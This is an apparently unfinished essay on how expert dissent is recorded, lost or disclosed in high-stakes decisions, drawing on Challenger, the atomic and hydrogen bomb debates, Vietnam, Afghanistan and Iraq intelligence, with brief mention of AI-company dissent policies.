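# Recording and preserving expert dissent in high-stakes decisions

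## What a dissent record is and how dissent gets lost

Organisations that take dangerous or irreversible decisions usually consult experts first, and the experts often disagree. A dissent record preserves in writing who objected, why, and how the people in charge responded. Military commands, intelligence services, regulators and engineering firms have had to decide how much of this to keep. Companies that build powerful AI systems face the same choice when their staff dispute the risks of a release.

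On the eve of the space shuttle Challenger's launch in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA in writing not to launch below 53 degrees Fahrenheit because they feared that the rubber O-rings in the rocket joints would not seal in the cold. Thiokol's management reversed the advice that night, NASA launched the next morning, and the shuttle exploded 73 seconds after lift-off. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the original written advice or the engineers' continuing opposition. The commissioners thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched that day if they had known all the facts.

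The engineers offered dissent, which is a reasoned judgement, by someone with a recognised advisory role, that the favoured decision or a finding it rests on is wrong. A decision record is the set of papers from which an outsider can tell what an organisation decided, who decided it, on what evidence and against what advice. The Rogers Commission went through "several inches of paper" from NASA's readiness reviews for this launch and found no mention of the O-ring problems.

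A contemporaneous record is a document written before or at the time of the decision, rather than a later memoir, interview or testimony. Roger Boisjoly, one of the Thiokol engineers, left both. After the decision he wrote in his notebook, which the trade publication GlobalSpec quotes, that he sincerely hoped the launch would not end in a catastrophe. In a later essay for the Online Ethics Center, he explained that the reversal had upset him so much that he did not remember a NASA manager asking whether anyone had anything else to say, a detail that an investigator would want to know.

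### Whistleblowing, resignation, vetoes and devil's advocates

Whistleblowing means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to an authority, inside or outside the organisation, under legal or policy protection. PEER's *Caught Between Conscience and Career* (2021), a guide for US public employees, describes it as disclosing breaches of public trust. Another such guide, the Government Accountability Project's *Truthtelling in Government* (2020), lists policy disagreements under the heading "Not Whistleblowing". An engineer who thinks her employer has misjudged a risk may not be accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

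The Project On Government Oversight's *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a review of dissent channels at six US federal agencies, found that whistleblower statutes do not always protect policy dissent. It gives the example of an Energy Department employee who believes that closing a programme for detecting nuclear explosions endangers the public. It is unclear whether the law would treat her objection as a protected disclosure of danger or as a debatable view about policy. US law does cover certain disclosures about the censorship of research, analysis or technical information, according to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Federal Scientist Whistleblowing*. A scientist might therefore have little protection for disagreeing with a risk estimate but more for revealing that a superior had suppressed her analysis.

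An adviser who resigns in protest shows how strongly she disagrees, but she may leave without writing down why, and she can no longer argue her case from inside the organization.

A veto stops a decision, while dissent leaves the decision-maker free to go ahead. Going ahead against the recommendation of an adviser or advisory body is called an override. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes both dissent and veto powers for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Technical staff would have a channel for dissent, and any of them could also halt a training run immediately. A board would have binding authority over whether to proceed.

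A devil's advocate argues against a plan because someone assigned her the role. Her arguments may be good, but they aren't evidence that a qualified person believed the plan was wrong. If a note-taker records them alongside sincere objections without marking which is which, the record is less useful to later readers.

### The six steps

An objection has to get through six steps before outsiders can learn from it. An adviser must voice it, someone must write it down, intermediaries must pass it to the decision-maker unaltered, the decision-maker must answer it, the organisation must keep the papers, and someone must disclose them. Even modest losses at each step add up. To take an invented figure, if four in five objections survived each step, about a quarter would survive all six (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26).

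At the earliest stage, dissent is typically lost because people don't voice it. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 full-time employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*. Thirty-four had at some time felt unable to raise a concern they thought important with their bosses, most often for fear of what others would think of them. The interviewees were part-time business students rather than senior advisers, and one such episode in a career was enough to be counted. A closer parallel is a review that the New York Federal Reserve commissioned after the financial crisis. POGO quotes the reviewers' finding that employees "saw issues but did not respond" and were afraid to contradict their superiors. Unvoiced objections leave no record, so a file without objections could mean that people agreed or that they were afraid to speak.

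An adviser who objects only aloud depends on others to hear the objection correctly and remember it. On the afternoon before the Challenger launch, two NASA managers took part in the same call with Thiokol. One told the Rogers Commission that he had heard a recommendation to delay; the other had heard questions that needed looking into. Committees usually guard against this with a minority statement, a separate text in which members who disagree with the group's report give their reasons. NASA now asks the two sides of a dispute to write a joint document with the agreed facts and each side's position. POGO notes that managers may waive the document in urgent cases and hear the parties orally instead. A last-minute launch decision would likely qualify as urgent.

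Written objections can still reach the decider as a softened summary. Milliken and colleagues review several studies in which subordinates toned down bad news when reporting it to their superiors. People who want promotion and distrust their supervisor appear to do this most, although the evidence is inconsistent. The Rogers Commission concluded that NASA "minimized" the shuttle's joint problems in management briefings and reports. Objections can be softened without anyone lying, as when one manager turns "do not release" into "some reviewers had reservations" and the next writes "reviewers gave detailed comments".

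A dissent may also receive no reply. Joseph Cassidy, a diplomat with 20 years' service, used the State Department's Dissent Channel about five years after the invasion of Iraq to challenge the US embassy's political strategy there. He told POGO that he did not recall a formal response. Long afterwards, he heard informally that his memo had merit, but not enough to stop "the train moving down the tracks". A decision-maker can answer an objection and still reject it, but without an answer, a later reader cannot tell whether the decision-maker weighed the reasons or never saw them.

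Papers that are destroyed are lost for good, but disorder and secrecy can also keep papers out of reach for decades. According to POGO, NASA has no central store of dissenting opinions, and the documents are scattered across its facilities and levels of management. The State Department kept a memo by Thomas Boyatt, who led its work on Cyprus during the Turkish invasion of 1974 and criticised US policy there. The department took more than 30 years to release it, and did so only after losing a lawsuit.

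The same memo illustrates selective release. When a House committee subpoenaed it in 1975, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger persuaded the members to accept an "amalgamation" of several memos instead. By Boyatt's account, staff cut up his text and mixed it with other material to disguise it. A published account can also record that someone dissented but omit the reasons. *The Decision to Use the Atomic Bomb* (Stimson, 1947) gives one sentence to the dissent of Ralph Bard, the Navy under-secretary who had come to favour warning Japan. Bard's reasons are in his one-page *Memorandum on the Use of S-1 Bomb* (Bard, 1945), written at the time.

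Kissinger argued that the originals should be withheld because diplomats had written them in confidence, and this argument deserves some weight. Exposure or punishment can produce a chilling effect, a reluctance to speak or write frankly. Chas Freeman, a former ambassador to Saudi Arabia, said in POGO's review that sometimes "people won't write the truth if they are afraid it will come out". People in an organisation that promises early disclosure may therefore keep some objections to themselves.

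### Reporting and resolution procedures

Many organisations try to protect the early steps with a dissent procedure, a standing rule that lets staff file a disagreement in writing and have it handled. POGO distinguishes two designs, one of which is a reporting procedure, where the objection goes to leaders who have to do little in response. The best-known example is the State Department's Dissent Channel. Messages go to the Secretary of State's policy planning staff, who usually reply within 60 days but don't have to address the argument.

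A resolution procedure requires someone to examine the objection and rule on it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally convenes a panel of at least three people. Where feasible, they come from outside the chains of command involved, and one is supposed to come from a list that the objector may supply. The panel agrees with the parties on a summary of the issues, investigates and reports. A senior official then decides, and an employee can appeal the decision.

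Hastings-Woodhouse describes consensus as the aim of a resolution procedure, but an official can rule without it. If the objector remains unpersuaded, the file holds both her reasons and the official's, whereas a reporting procedure may leave only hers. Resolution takes time and managers' attention, and the objector usually has to give up her anonymity because a panel needs to question her. The NRC lets a surrogate act for the objector so that she can stay anonymous. POGO found resolution procedures mostly in agencies where the disputes are technical, which is one reason Hastings-Woodhouse recommends them for AI development.

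Actual rules can fall between the two. Under OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the compliance team reviews an AI safety concern with subject experts and may pass it to senior leaders or a board committee. The review is meant to establish whether the right people are deciding with enough information. OpenAI says this is not a formal investigation, and the policy does not require anyone to rule on whether the employee was right. The policy is therefore closer to a reporting procedure, though it provides more review than the State Department guarantees.

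### Seven advisers and one average

Objections can be lost in the final summary even when all of them were recorded. Suppose a company asks seven advisers for the probability that deploying an AI system will cause severe harm. Five say 1% and two say 20%. The company's rule is not to deploy if the probability is above 5%.

The median, the middle of the seven answers in order, is 1%, so the company deploys. The mean is (5 × 1% + 2 × 20%) / 7, or about 6.4%, so the company doesn't deploy. The geometric mean, another common way to combine estimates, is the seventh root of the seven answers multiplied together. It is about 2.4%, so the company deploys. The advisers' opinions are the same in all three cases, so whoever chooses which average to use decides the outcome, perhaps without noticing.

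Each average has a weakness. The median would stay at 1% even if the two dissenters said 90% and a third adviser joined them. Every answer affects the mean, so one adviser could push it over the limit by answering anything above 29% while the other six said 1%.

If five people put a risk at 1% and two put it at 20%, a secretary who writes "the group judged the risk low" hides both the split and the choice of average. The mean is 6.4%, which nobody in the group believes. The secretary's sentence also leaves out why two people gave the higher estimate. Perhaps they had noticed that the safety tests covered only short tasks, while customers would run the system for days. If they are right about that and its importance, 20% may be the better estimate. If the other five have already allowed for it, 1% may be better.

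The dissenters' reasons matter to the decision because they help the decider judge which estimate is correct. Let *p* be her probability that the dissenters' estimate is correct, with the majority's correct otherwise. Her own estimate of the risk is then 20% × *p* + 1% × (1 − *p*), which exceeds 5% once *p* is above 4/19, or about 21%. Taking the mean amounts to setting *p* at 2/7, or about 29%, simply because two of the seven advisers dissented. Reading their reasons gives her a better basis for choosing *p* than a head count, whereas a summary that gave only the seven figures would leave her guessing.

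### What a dissent record is for

A dissent record can improve the decision at hand, support accountability later, or help an organisation learn from outcomes. Each purpose requires different evidence. Showing that dissent improves decisions requires evidence that objections reached the decider in time and that deciders who receive objections choose better than those who do not. A single dramatic case cannot establish this. Accountability requires only a dated, unaltered document showing that a named decider received specific advice, and the document can be useful even if the dissenter was wrong.

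Learning is the most demanding, because someone has to follow up the warnings that proved wrong as well as those that proved right. Suppose the company in the invented case deploys and nothing bad happens. The majority gave that result a 99% chance and the dissenters 80%, so it favours the majority by a factor of only 1.24. It would take about 14 uneventful deployments, independent and equally risky, to favour the majority by 20 to 1, whereas a single severe harm would favour the dissenters by that much. An organisation will overrate its dissenters if it files only the objections that came true, and underrate them if it treats each uneventful deployment as proof that they were wrong.

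Several kinds of evidence bear on these purposes. Archives hold papers from before anyone knew the outcome, but only what someone wrote down and kept. Official inquiries can gather documents and question witnesses, usually after something has gone wrong. Records of dissent procedures provide counts of filings and rulings, along with complaints of reprisal. When an institution starts publishing its deliberations, researchers can compare how members spoke before and after. Experiments on groups can isolate cause and effect, though the participants are mostly volunteers with little to lose. AI companies' rules set out what staff are supposed to record, but not whether they do. Public disputes sometimes reveal internal objections at those companies, often only through one side's account.

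## What archives show: the atomic bomb, the hydrogen bomb and Vietnam

In the summer of 1945, scientists and officials inside the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, disagreed about how to use the first weapons. Some of them wrote down their objections before anyone knew what the bombs would do or that Japan would surrender in August. The government later declassified these papers, and *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II* (Burr, 2005) reproduces many of them with notes on how historians have interpreted them. Readers can trace an objection from its author to the last official it reached.

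### Objections written before Hiroshima

Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, took advice on the bomb from a small Interim Committee. On 31 May 1945 the committee agreed that the most desirable target would be a vital war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses. A few days later its secretary noted, in a memorandum that Burr reproduces, that the attack should come "without prior warning". Arthur Compton, who directed the project's Metallurgical Laboratory at the University of Chicago, briefed his staff on the committee's findings on 2 June. The briefing led to "a flurry of activity", according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. On 11 June, seven of the staff, chaired by the physicist James Franck, finished a paper opposing a surprise attack.

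*The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) started from the premise that the American monopoly could not last. It considered three ways to keep the country safe without an international agreement and rejected each one. Secrecy would fail because British, French and Soviet scientists already knew the basic facts. Buying up the world's uranium would fail because a country as large as the Soviet Union was almost certain to have some of its own. A bigger arsenal would not protect American cities from a surprise attack, and an enemy who feared being outgunned might be tempted to strike first.

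The remaining option was an agreement. The committee thought an unannounced attack on Japan could ruin the chances of getting one, because other nations would hardly trust a country that had secretly prepared such a weapon and then suddenly released it. The seven members proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. They did not rule out using it on Japan afterwards if the United Nations and the American public approved.

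The committee also wrote for readers who thought international control was hopeless. On that view, an arms race was inevitable and the first use of the bomb would start it, so the United States should delay the start while it extended its lead. The committee expected that building a substantial stockpile would take another five or six years. Since its advice was the same whether or not control was possible, a critic had to object on other grounds, most obviously that ending the war sooner was worth more than either benefit.

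The committee predicted how long the American lead would last more accurately than it predicted the bomb's power. It gave other countries three or four years to catch up, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later, in August 1949. But it suggested that a bomb equal to 20,000 tons of TNT might be ten years away, and it doubted that the first bombs would be strong enough to break Japan's will. Burr puts the Nagasaki bomb, dropped two months later, at about 21,000 tons. The committee may have underestimated the bomb's power because the Chicago laboratory worked on its fuel rather than its design. A reader in 1945 who knew the expected yield would have had a good reason to discount this part of the committee's argument.

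Compton sent the report to Stimson on 12 June with a memorandum that raised doubts about its recommendations but urged Stimson to study them. Four days later the Interim Committee's Scientific Panel, made up of J. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Compton himself, in effect replied. The panel acknowledged that scientists were not unanimous, but it could propose no demonstration likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". It also wanted the United States to tell its main allies about the bomb before using it. Burr calls the panel's disagreement with the Chicago scientists tacit, and the panel did not work through the Franck committee's reasoning about an arms race.

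On 21 June the Interim Committee reaffirmed that the United States should use the bomb at the earliest opportunity. Five days later, Stimson's special assistant, George Harrison, sent him a summary of the Franck Report's main arguments. The summary is better evidence of an attempt to give Stimson the report's reasons than the covering memorandum is, but it came after his advisers had twice decided in favour of using the bomb.

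Atomic Archive lists Ralph Bard, the Navy under-secretary, as a member of the Interim Committee, so his memorandum of 27 June opposed the advice of his own group. Bard wanted to give Japan two or three days' warning. He also suspected that the Japanese government was looking for an opportunity to surrender, and proposed that American emissaries meet Japanese representatives after the coming Allied summit. The emissaries would describe the bomb and the Soviet position, and pass on any assurances that the president chose to give about the emperor. He thought nobody's estimate of the plan's chances was worth much, and wrote that "the only way to find out is to try it out".

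Harrison passed the memorandum to Stimson the next day, and the documents do not trace it further. Gar Alperovitz, a historian who argues that the United States used the bomb chiefly to impress the Soviet Union, cites evidence that Bard also put his case to President Truman in person. Truman supposedly replied that he had already looked into the question of a warning. Barton Bernstein, a Stanford historian, points out that Bard later denied any such meeting and that the White House appointment logs support him. Burr reports both positions. The evidence is too weak to say that Truman heard Bard's argument and rejected it.

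The last written objection came from Leo Szilard, a contributor to the Franck Report, who tried to reach the president directly. About 68 project scientists signed his petition of 17 July. They warned of an arms race and asked Truman to publish detailed surrender terms, but did not explicitly reject military use. Truman had already left for Europe and never saw the petition. It is now in the same folder of the War Department's files as the Franck Report and the Scientific Panel's reply.

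A poll of 150 scientists at the Chicago laboratory that July gives some idea of how typical the petitioners were. Compton and a colleague, Farrington Daniels, published the results in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1948. Fifteen per cent wanted the most effective military use of the bomb. Forty-six per cent chose a "military demonstration" in Japan followed by a new chance to surrender. Twenty-six per cent preferred a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, 11% a public demonstration without military use, and 2% complete secrecy. An official could add the first two groups and report that 61% favoured using the bomb on Japan. Szilard could add the middle three and report that 83% wanted some kind of demonstration first. Both sums are correct, and both depend on how the 46% who chose a "military demonstration" are counted.

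The scientists also could not point to a single decision to oppose. *Four Days in May*, a study of Stimson's part in these events, notes that Truman never signed an order to use the bomb. The military directive of 25 July grew out of discussions that in some cases went back years. The historian Robert Norris, quoted by Burr, describes Truman's choice as "a decision not to override previous plans". An adviser may write a strong memorandum against such a plan and still find no meeting where anyone is considering whether to go ahead.

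Spoken objections have survived by luck. On 29 May the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, warned of the "opprobrium" that might follow from an ill-considered use of the bomb. Historians know this because John McCloy, the assistant secretary of war, wrote up the conversation. According to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015), Marshall is the only high official whose doubts about using the bomb against cities were recorded before Hiroshima.

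McCloy's own intervention is less well documented. He later recalled that, at the White House on 18 June, he suggested letting Japan keep its emperor and, if that failed, telling Tokyo about the bomb. The minutes of the meeting refer only to "certain other matters". In the historian Forrest Pogue's account, McCloy instead raised the subject by asking why they should not use the bomb. Burr notes that no document records that part of the discussion.

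The public could read the Franck Report's recommendation in 1946, but Army censors had inked over passages in every copy of the report, including the original. According to notes on the transcription, a censor changed "million" to "thousand" in a comparison of the bomb's power with that of a rocket, and blotted out one sentence entirely. The report's plainest criticism of who was making the decision was that it should not be left to "military tacticians alone". The censor replaced this with a vaguer phrase about considerations of military tactics.

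Other texts took longer to become public. When Szilard asked to publish his petition soon after Hiroshima, the Army classified it. Stimson's 1947 article gave Bard's position but not his reasons. Walker's survey of the scholarship, *The Decision to Use the Bomb*, lists the Manhattan Project's records among the newly opened sources that historians used in the 1970s.

### Objections remembered afterwards

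After the war, several commanders said they had thought the bomb unnecessary. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, called it "barbarous" in his memoirs and wrote that Japan was already defeated and ready to surrender. According to Walker, Alperovitz holds that Leahy, Bard and General Dwight Eisenhower, the Allied commander in Europe, all told Truman that the bomb was not needed. If he is right, Truman overrode three senior advisers, but the appointment logs cast doubt on the claim about Bard.

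The best-known account of what Leahy said in 1945 comes from Truman's 1955 memoirs. Truman wrote that Leahy, speaking as an expert in explosives, had assured him that the bomb would never go off. This was a technical prediction, unrelated to morality or Japanese weakness. Truman was also recalling events from ten years earlier and had a decision to defend, but his account casts doubt on the picture of Leahy as a dissenter whose warning Truman ignored.

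Eisenhower's case has produced the longest argument. In his 1948 war memoir, he wrote that he had told Stimson he hoped the United States would never have to use such a weapon, because he disliked seeing the country take the lead in introducing something so horrible. He added that his views "were not based on any analysis of the subject". He expanded the story in *Mandate for Change* (1963), a memoir of his presidency quoted in Stanford University's *Critical Thinking* (2012), writing that he had believed in July 1945 that Japan was seeking to surrender with a minimum loss of face, and that Stimson had been furious with him.

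In *A-bomb Scholarship*, a reply to a critic, the historian Robert Maddox says it is demonstrably false that Eisenhower was with Stimson when news of the first atomic test arrived, as Eisenhower claimed in 1963. General Omar Bradley's memoirs describe Eisenhower confronting Truman over lunch on 20 July. According to Maddox, Bradley's ghostwriter admitted in writing that, after Bradley's death, he had made up the confrontation, and Eisenhower never claimed to have protested at that lunch.

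In a 1987 article, Bernstein argued that Eisenhower had not objected. After checking as many corroborating sources as he could find, he concluded that the conversation with Stimson probably never took place and that Eisenhower had likely misremembered it. A New Yorker extract in History News Network's *What Presidents Talk About When They Talk About Hiroshima* sets out this view and suggests a motive, since the story made Eisenhower look like a morally centred military man.

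A diary that came to light in 2015 adds some evidence. An aide to Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, wrote that at a dinner on 4 October 1945 Eisenhower mentioned that he "had hoped that the war might have ended" without the bomb. So Eisenhower did not invent his misgivings for his 1948 book. But the dinner took place two months after Hiroshima, and he could have held that hope in July without telling anyone. The diary makes his regret more credible but does not weaken Bernstein's doubt about the conversation. The Japan Times (2015) nevertheless introduced the diary by stating as established fact that Eisenhower had asked Truman before the bombings not to use nuclear arms.

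Even when commanders' regrets were sincere, their reasons could differ from those of the Chicago scientists. The extract in History News Network explains that many commanders resented the credit the bomb received for ending the war and feared it would become an excuse to cut funding for conventional forces. When they called the bomb unnecessary, they meant that ordinary bombing had already destroyed Japan's cities. A single list of opponents that included Leahy, Eisenhower, Franck and Bard would therefore combine people who disagreed about a great deal. Texts from the time show these differences because the writers gave their reasons before they knew which ones would sound good.

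### The hydrogen bomb report of 1949

Four years later, Oppenheimer and Fermi had to advise on a larger weapon. After the Soviet test of August 1949, some American scientists and officials pressed for a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, which would use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and had no obvious upper limit on its power. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of developing nuclear weapons, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by Oppenheimer, for an opinion. Eight of the committee's nine members met in late October and reported on the 30th.

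All eight hoped that the world could avoid the hydrogen bomb, were reluctant for the United States to take the initiative, and thought it wrong "at the present moment" to commit to an all-out effort. They took this position even though they estimated that a concerted attack on the problem had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. In the same report, they recommended more work on atomic weapons of the existing kind, including smaller ones for battlefield use.

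The members disagreed about how firm the American refusal should be, and explained their positions in two annexes. Six of them, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, the president of Harvard, wanted an unconditional commitment not to build the bomb, and wrote that nobody should ever produce it. They feared that it might become a weapon of genocide because its destructive power had no limit, and they thought the United States could set an example of restraint in war by declining to build it.

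Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another Nobel laureate, signed the minority annex. Their moral language was, if anything, harsher than the majority's, since they called the bomb "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light", but their policy was more conditional. They wanted the president to invite other nations to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought that if a country broke the pledge, the United States would probably detect the test, and that the existing stock of atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. A summary describing the committee only as "opposed, with a minority dissenting" would have suggested that Fermi and Rabi favoured the bomb.

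The missing ninth member was Glenn Seaborg, a chemist who had signed the Franck Report and was in Sweden during the meeting. Two weeks earlier, he had written to Oppenheimer that he deplored the idea of a great effort on the bomb but could not conclude that the country should not make one. The committee's report separates positions more carefully than almost any other document of its kind, but it omits the view of Seaborg, the one member who leaned toward developing the bomb.

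The commissioners were divided, and Truman referred the question to Dean Acheson, the Secretary of State, Louis Johnson, the Secretary of Defense, and David Lilienthal, the Commission's chairman. On 31 January 1950 they brought him a recommendation to go ahead. Lilienthal had signed it but used the meeting to explain his reservations. Participants later recalled that the meeting lasted about seven minutes. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, was told they could, and said the United States then had no choice. His public statement that day did not mention the advisory committee or answer its arguments.

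In December 1953, the Commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges dealt mainly with his past Communist associations but also included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. One allegation was that he had arranged for senior staff at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory to see the majority and minority annexes, in order to turn them against the project. At the hearing in 1954, he testified that there had been no communication with Seaborg before the 1949 meeting. The Commission's lawyer then produced Seaborg's letter.

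The hearing board voted two to one against restoring Oppenheimer's clearance. It found him loyal but called his conduct in the hydrogen bomb programme "disturbing". The Commission upheld the result by four votes to one, but on the grounds of his character and associations, and said he had been entitled to his opinion in the 1949 debate. The Department of Energy, the Commission's successor, vacated the decision in 2022. Oppenheimer's advice alone does not explain why he lost his clearance, but the government did turn a confidential advisory opinion into a formal charge, and anyone drafting a minority annex in 1955 could see that.

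The Commission published the hearing transcript in June 1954, so the public learned a good deal about the dispute within five years. The report stayed secret much longer, until Herbert York, a physicist who had directed one of the weapons laboratories, printed it in *The Advisors* in 1976. York thought the committee's advice had been sound and that the United States could have waited at little risk. But Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or a weakness and carried on. If Sakharov is right, Fermi and Rabi's pledge would have failed, although the attempt might have done little harm.

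### George Ball's memorandum on Vietnam

In the autumn of 1964 Lyndon Johnson's administration had some 20,000 military personnel in South Vietnam and was preparing plans to bomb the North. George Ball, the second-ranking official in the State Department, thought this was a mistake. In a 67-page memorandum dated 5 October, he questioned the assumptions underlying American policy.

Ball argued that bombing would not persuade North Vietnam to give up. North Vietnam would more likely respond by sending its own troops south, which would create pressure to send American ground forces. Each step would make the next harder to refuse, and once "on the tiger's back" the United States could not be sure of choosing where to get off. He compared four options: continuing as before, taking over the ground war, bombing the North to improve the American bargaining position, and seeking a political settlement.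 He recommended exploring a settlement.

Ball gave the memorandum to Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy. They discussed it with him in November and rejected its argument. In his memoirs, Ball recalled that McNamara seemed shocked and implied that it was imprudent to put such doubts on paper. None of the three took the document to Johnson. In late February 1965, Ball gave a copy to Bill Moyers, a presidential aide, who passed it on to Johnson. By Ball's account, Johnson read it closely and questioned him about particular points. But Johnson had already approved a sustained bombing campaign on 13 February. The bombing began on 2 March, and the first Marine combat units landed six days later.

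The memorandum's text and date are well established, but much of the story of how officials received it comes from Ball, who had an interest in telling it well. It's also fair to ask why Ball, who saw the president often, waited nearly five months to go around his colleagues. He wrote further memoranda in 1965, and Johnson debated them with him in front of the other advisers before sending more troops in July. Johnson was therefore warned, but months were lost while bombing was still a proposal.

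James Thomson, who had worked on Asian policy at the White House and the State Department, wrote in *The Atlantic* in 1968 that Ball's colleagues in the Johnson administration had encouraged him to act as devil's advocate. This let Ball feel that he had done his duty and the others feel that they had heard the other side. But Ball believed what he was saying, and the label made his views easier to discount. *The Atlantic* published his memorandum in July 1972, nearly eight years after he wrote it, and called it a prophecy in the headline.

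### The withdrawal from Afghanistan

Most of the papers on recent decisions are still secret, so outsiders depend on what participants say. President Biden announced in April 2021 that all American troops would leave Afghanistan. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August, while the withdrawal was still under way. Three days later an ABC News interviewer asked Biden whether his military advisers had told him to keep 2,500 troops there. He answered, "No one said that to me that I can recall."

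On 28 September two generals testified under oath before the Senate Armed Services Committee. Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said he had recommended keeping 2,500 troops and had believed that withdrawing them would cause the Afghan army, and eventually the government, to collapse. Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said he had held a similar view since the autumn of 2020. Both declined to say exactly what they had told the president. Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin testified that Biden had received and considered their input. The White House replied that the advice had been split.

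Milley also testified that on 9 November 2020 Mark Esper, then Defense Secretary under President Trump, sent a memorandum recommending that between 2,500 and 4,500 troops stay until the Taliban met certain conditions. Two days later Milley received a signed order to withdraw all troops by 15 January, which the administration then replaced with an order to reduce the number to 2,500. The public therefore has sworn evidence of a written recommendation to Trump, but for the advice to Biden it has testimony about opinions and a denial that Biden qualified with "that I can recall".

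Biden very likely overrode his senior commanders, since their sworn accounts agree with each other and Austin's fits with them. Until the records of Biden's meetings are open, it will remain uncertain whether he heard the figure of 2,500 troops, who gave it to him and what reasons they gave. The fall of Kabul bears out McKenzie's forecast of collapse, but it doesn't show that 2,500 troops would have held the country. The Taliban had largely refrained from attacking Americans on the understanding that the Americans were leaving, and the witnesses accepted that staying might have meant fighting again and sending reinforcements.

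### Which dissents survive, and which prove right

The written dissents described here came from unusual people. Franck and Rabi had Nobel Prizes, Bard and Ball held offices just below the cabinet, and Ball was a lawyer who could sustain an argument for 67 pages. A technician at the Chicago laboratory with the same worries as Franck would not have had Compton to take them to Stimson. Editors then make a further selection from what the archives hold. Burr explains that he went through the footnotes of books and articles and picked documents that participants in the historical controversy had cited. This is a sensible way to build a teaching collection, but an objection that no historian has cited is unlikely to be included.

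The outcome of a decision also affects which dissents people look for. Suppose, with invented figures, that advisers write 100 dissents and 20 prove right. Journalists and historians want to know who saw the disaster coming, so half of the correct dissents eventually become well known, but only one in twenty of the mistaken ones does. Readers will then know of ten correct dissents and four mistaken ones. They will conclude from accurate records that dissenters are right about 70% of the time, when the true figure is 20%. *The Atlantic* would have had little reason to print Ball's memorandum in 1972 if the bombing had brought a quick settlement.

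A disaster may also seem to prove a dissenter's advice right when it only supports the forecast. In April 1965 John McCone, the director of the Central Intelligence Agency, also sent his colleagues a dissent, though it is generally less famous than Ball's memorandum. He warned that American ground troops would get bogged down in jungle fighting that they could not win, which is close to what Ball feared, but he recommended much heavier bombing of the North. The course of the war supported both men's forecast without showing which of their opposite recommendations would have turned out better.

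Historians also have not settled whether the dissenters of 1945 were right. Walker found a consensus among scholars that the United States did not need the bomb to avoid an invasion and end the war within a relatively short time. He thought it much harder to determine whether the bomb shortened the war at all. Bernstein, a prominent critic of the official account, doubts that a demonstration, a change in the surrender terms or any other single alternative would have forced a prompt surrender. He argues that even a combination of them might not have forced one before November. Franck and Bard were sincere and wrote before the bomb was used, but neither fact establishes whether their plans would have worked.

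To find out how often dissenters are right, a researcher needs to start from a complete file rather than a famous memorandum. She could take every paper on the bomb that reached Stimson's office in June 1945, or every paper on Vietnam that Johnson's advisers circulated in the first half of 1965, and write down what each author predicted before comparing it with what happened. She would have to test the majority's forecasts in the same way. She would still miss spoken objections that nobody recorded, like McCloy's on 18 June, and objections that people kept to themselves.

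## What official inquiries found: Iraq intelligence and two space shuttles

Official investigators can sometimes establish who heard an objection, what they passed on, and where the argument weakened by comparing secret papers with several people's accounts of the same conversation. They did this for the 2002 intelligence on Iraq's weapons and for the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, though they already knew that each case had ended badly.

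### How the Iraq estimate recorded disagreement

A National Intelligence Estimate gives the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies on a question. An agency that disagrees can have its view printed under its own name. Estimates commonly take months, but the agencies finished the Iraq estimate in weeks in autumn 2002 because Congress was about to vote on war. The declassified part, *Key Judgments [from October 2002 NIE]* (2002), contains the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and, "in the view of most agencies", was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme.

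The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) disagreed about the nuclear programme. It accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons and was making at least a limited effort to maintain the relevant capabilities. But it did not think the activities the agencies had detected made a compelling case that Iraq was pursuing "an integrated and comprehensive approach" to getting a weapon. INR therefore declined to guess when such a programme had restarted or when it might produce a bomb.

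Much of the argument concerned high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for the rotors of centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to enrich it. The Energy Department's technical experts judged the tubes poorly suited to this. INR accepted their judgement and added that Iraq wanted very large quantities, had tested the tubes in ways that did not fit a nuclear use, and had made little effort to hide the purchases. INR thought the tubes were much more likely to be for artillery rockets.

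The Energy Department and INR both disputed the evidence from the tubes, but the Energy Department still agreed with the majority that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. INR relied partly on the Energy Department's expertise about the tubes, so a tally of dissenting agencies would count one technical judgement twice. A reader needs the agencies' reasons to see this.

A recorded dissent can still be hard to use if it is far from the claim it disputes. Page 24 of the estimate mentions a reported deal for Iraq to buy uranium from Niger, but INR's opinion that such claims about African uranium were "highly dubious" is in an annex on page 84.

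### What the public could read

A few days later, the government published the CIA's unclassified white paper, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The two documents share much of their wording, so a reader can compare them claim by claim.

| Claim | Classified estimate | Public white paper |
|---|---|---|
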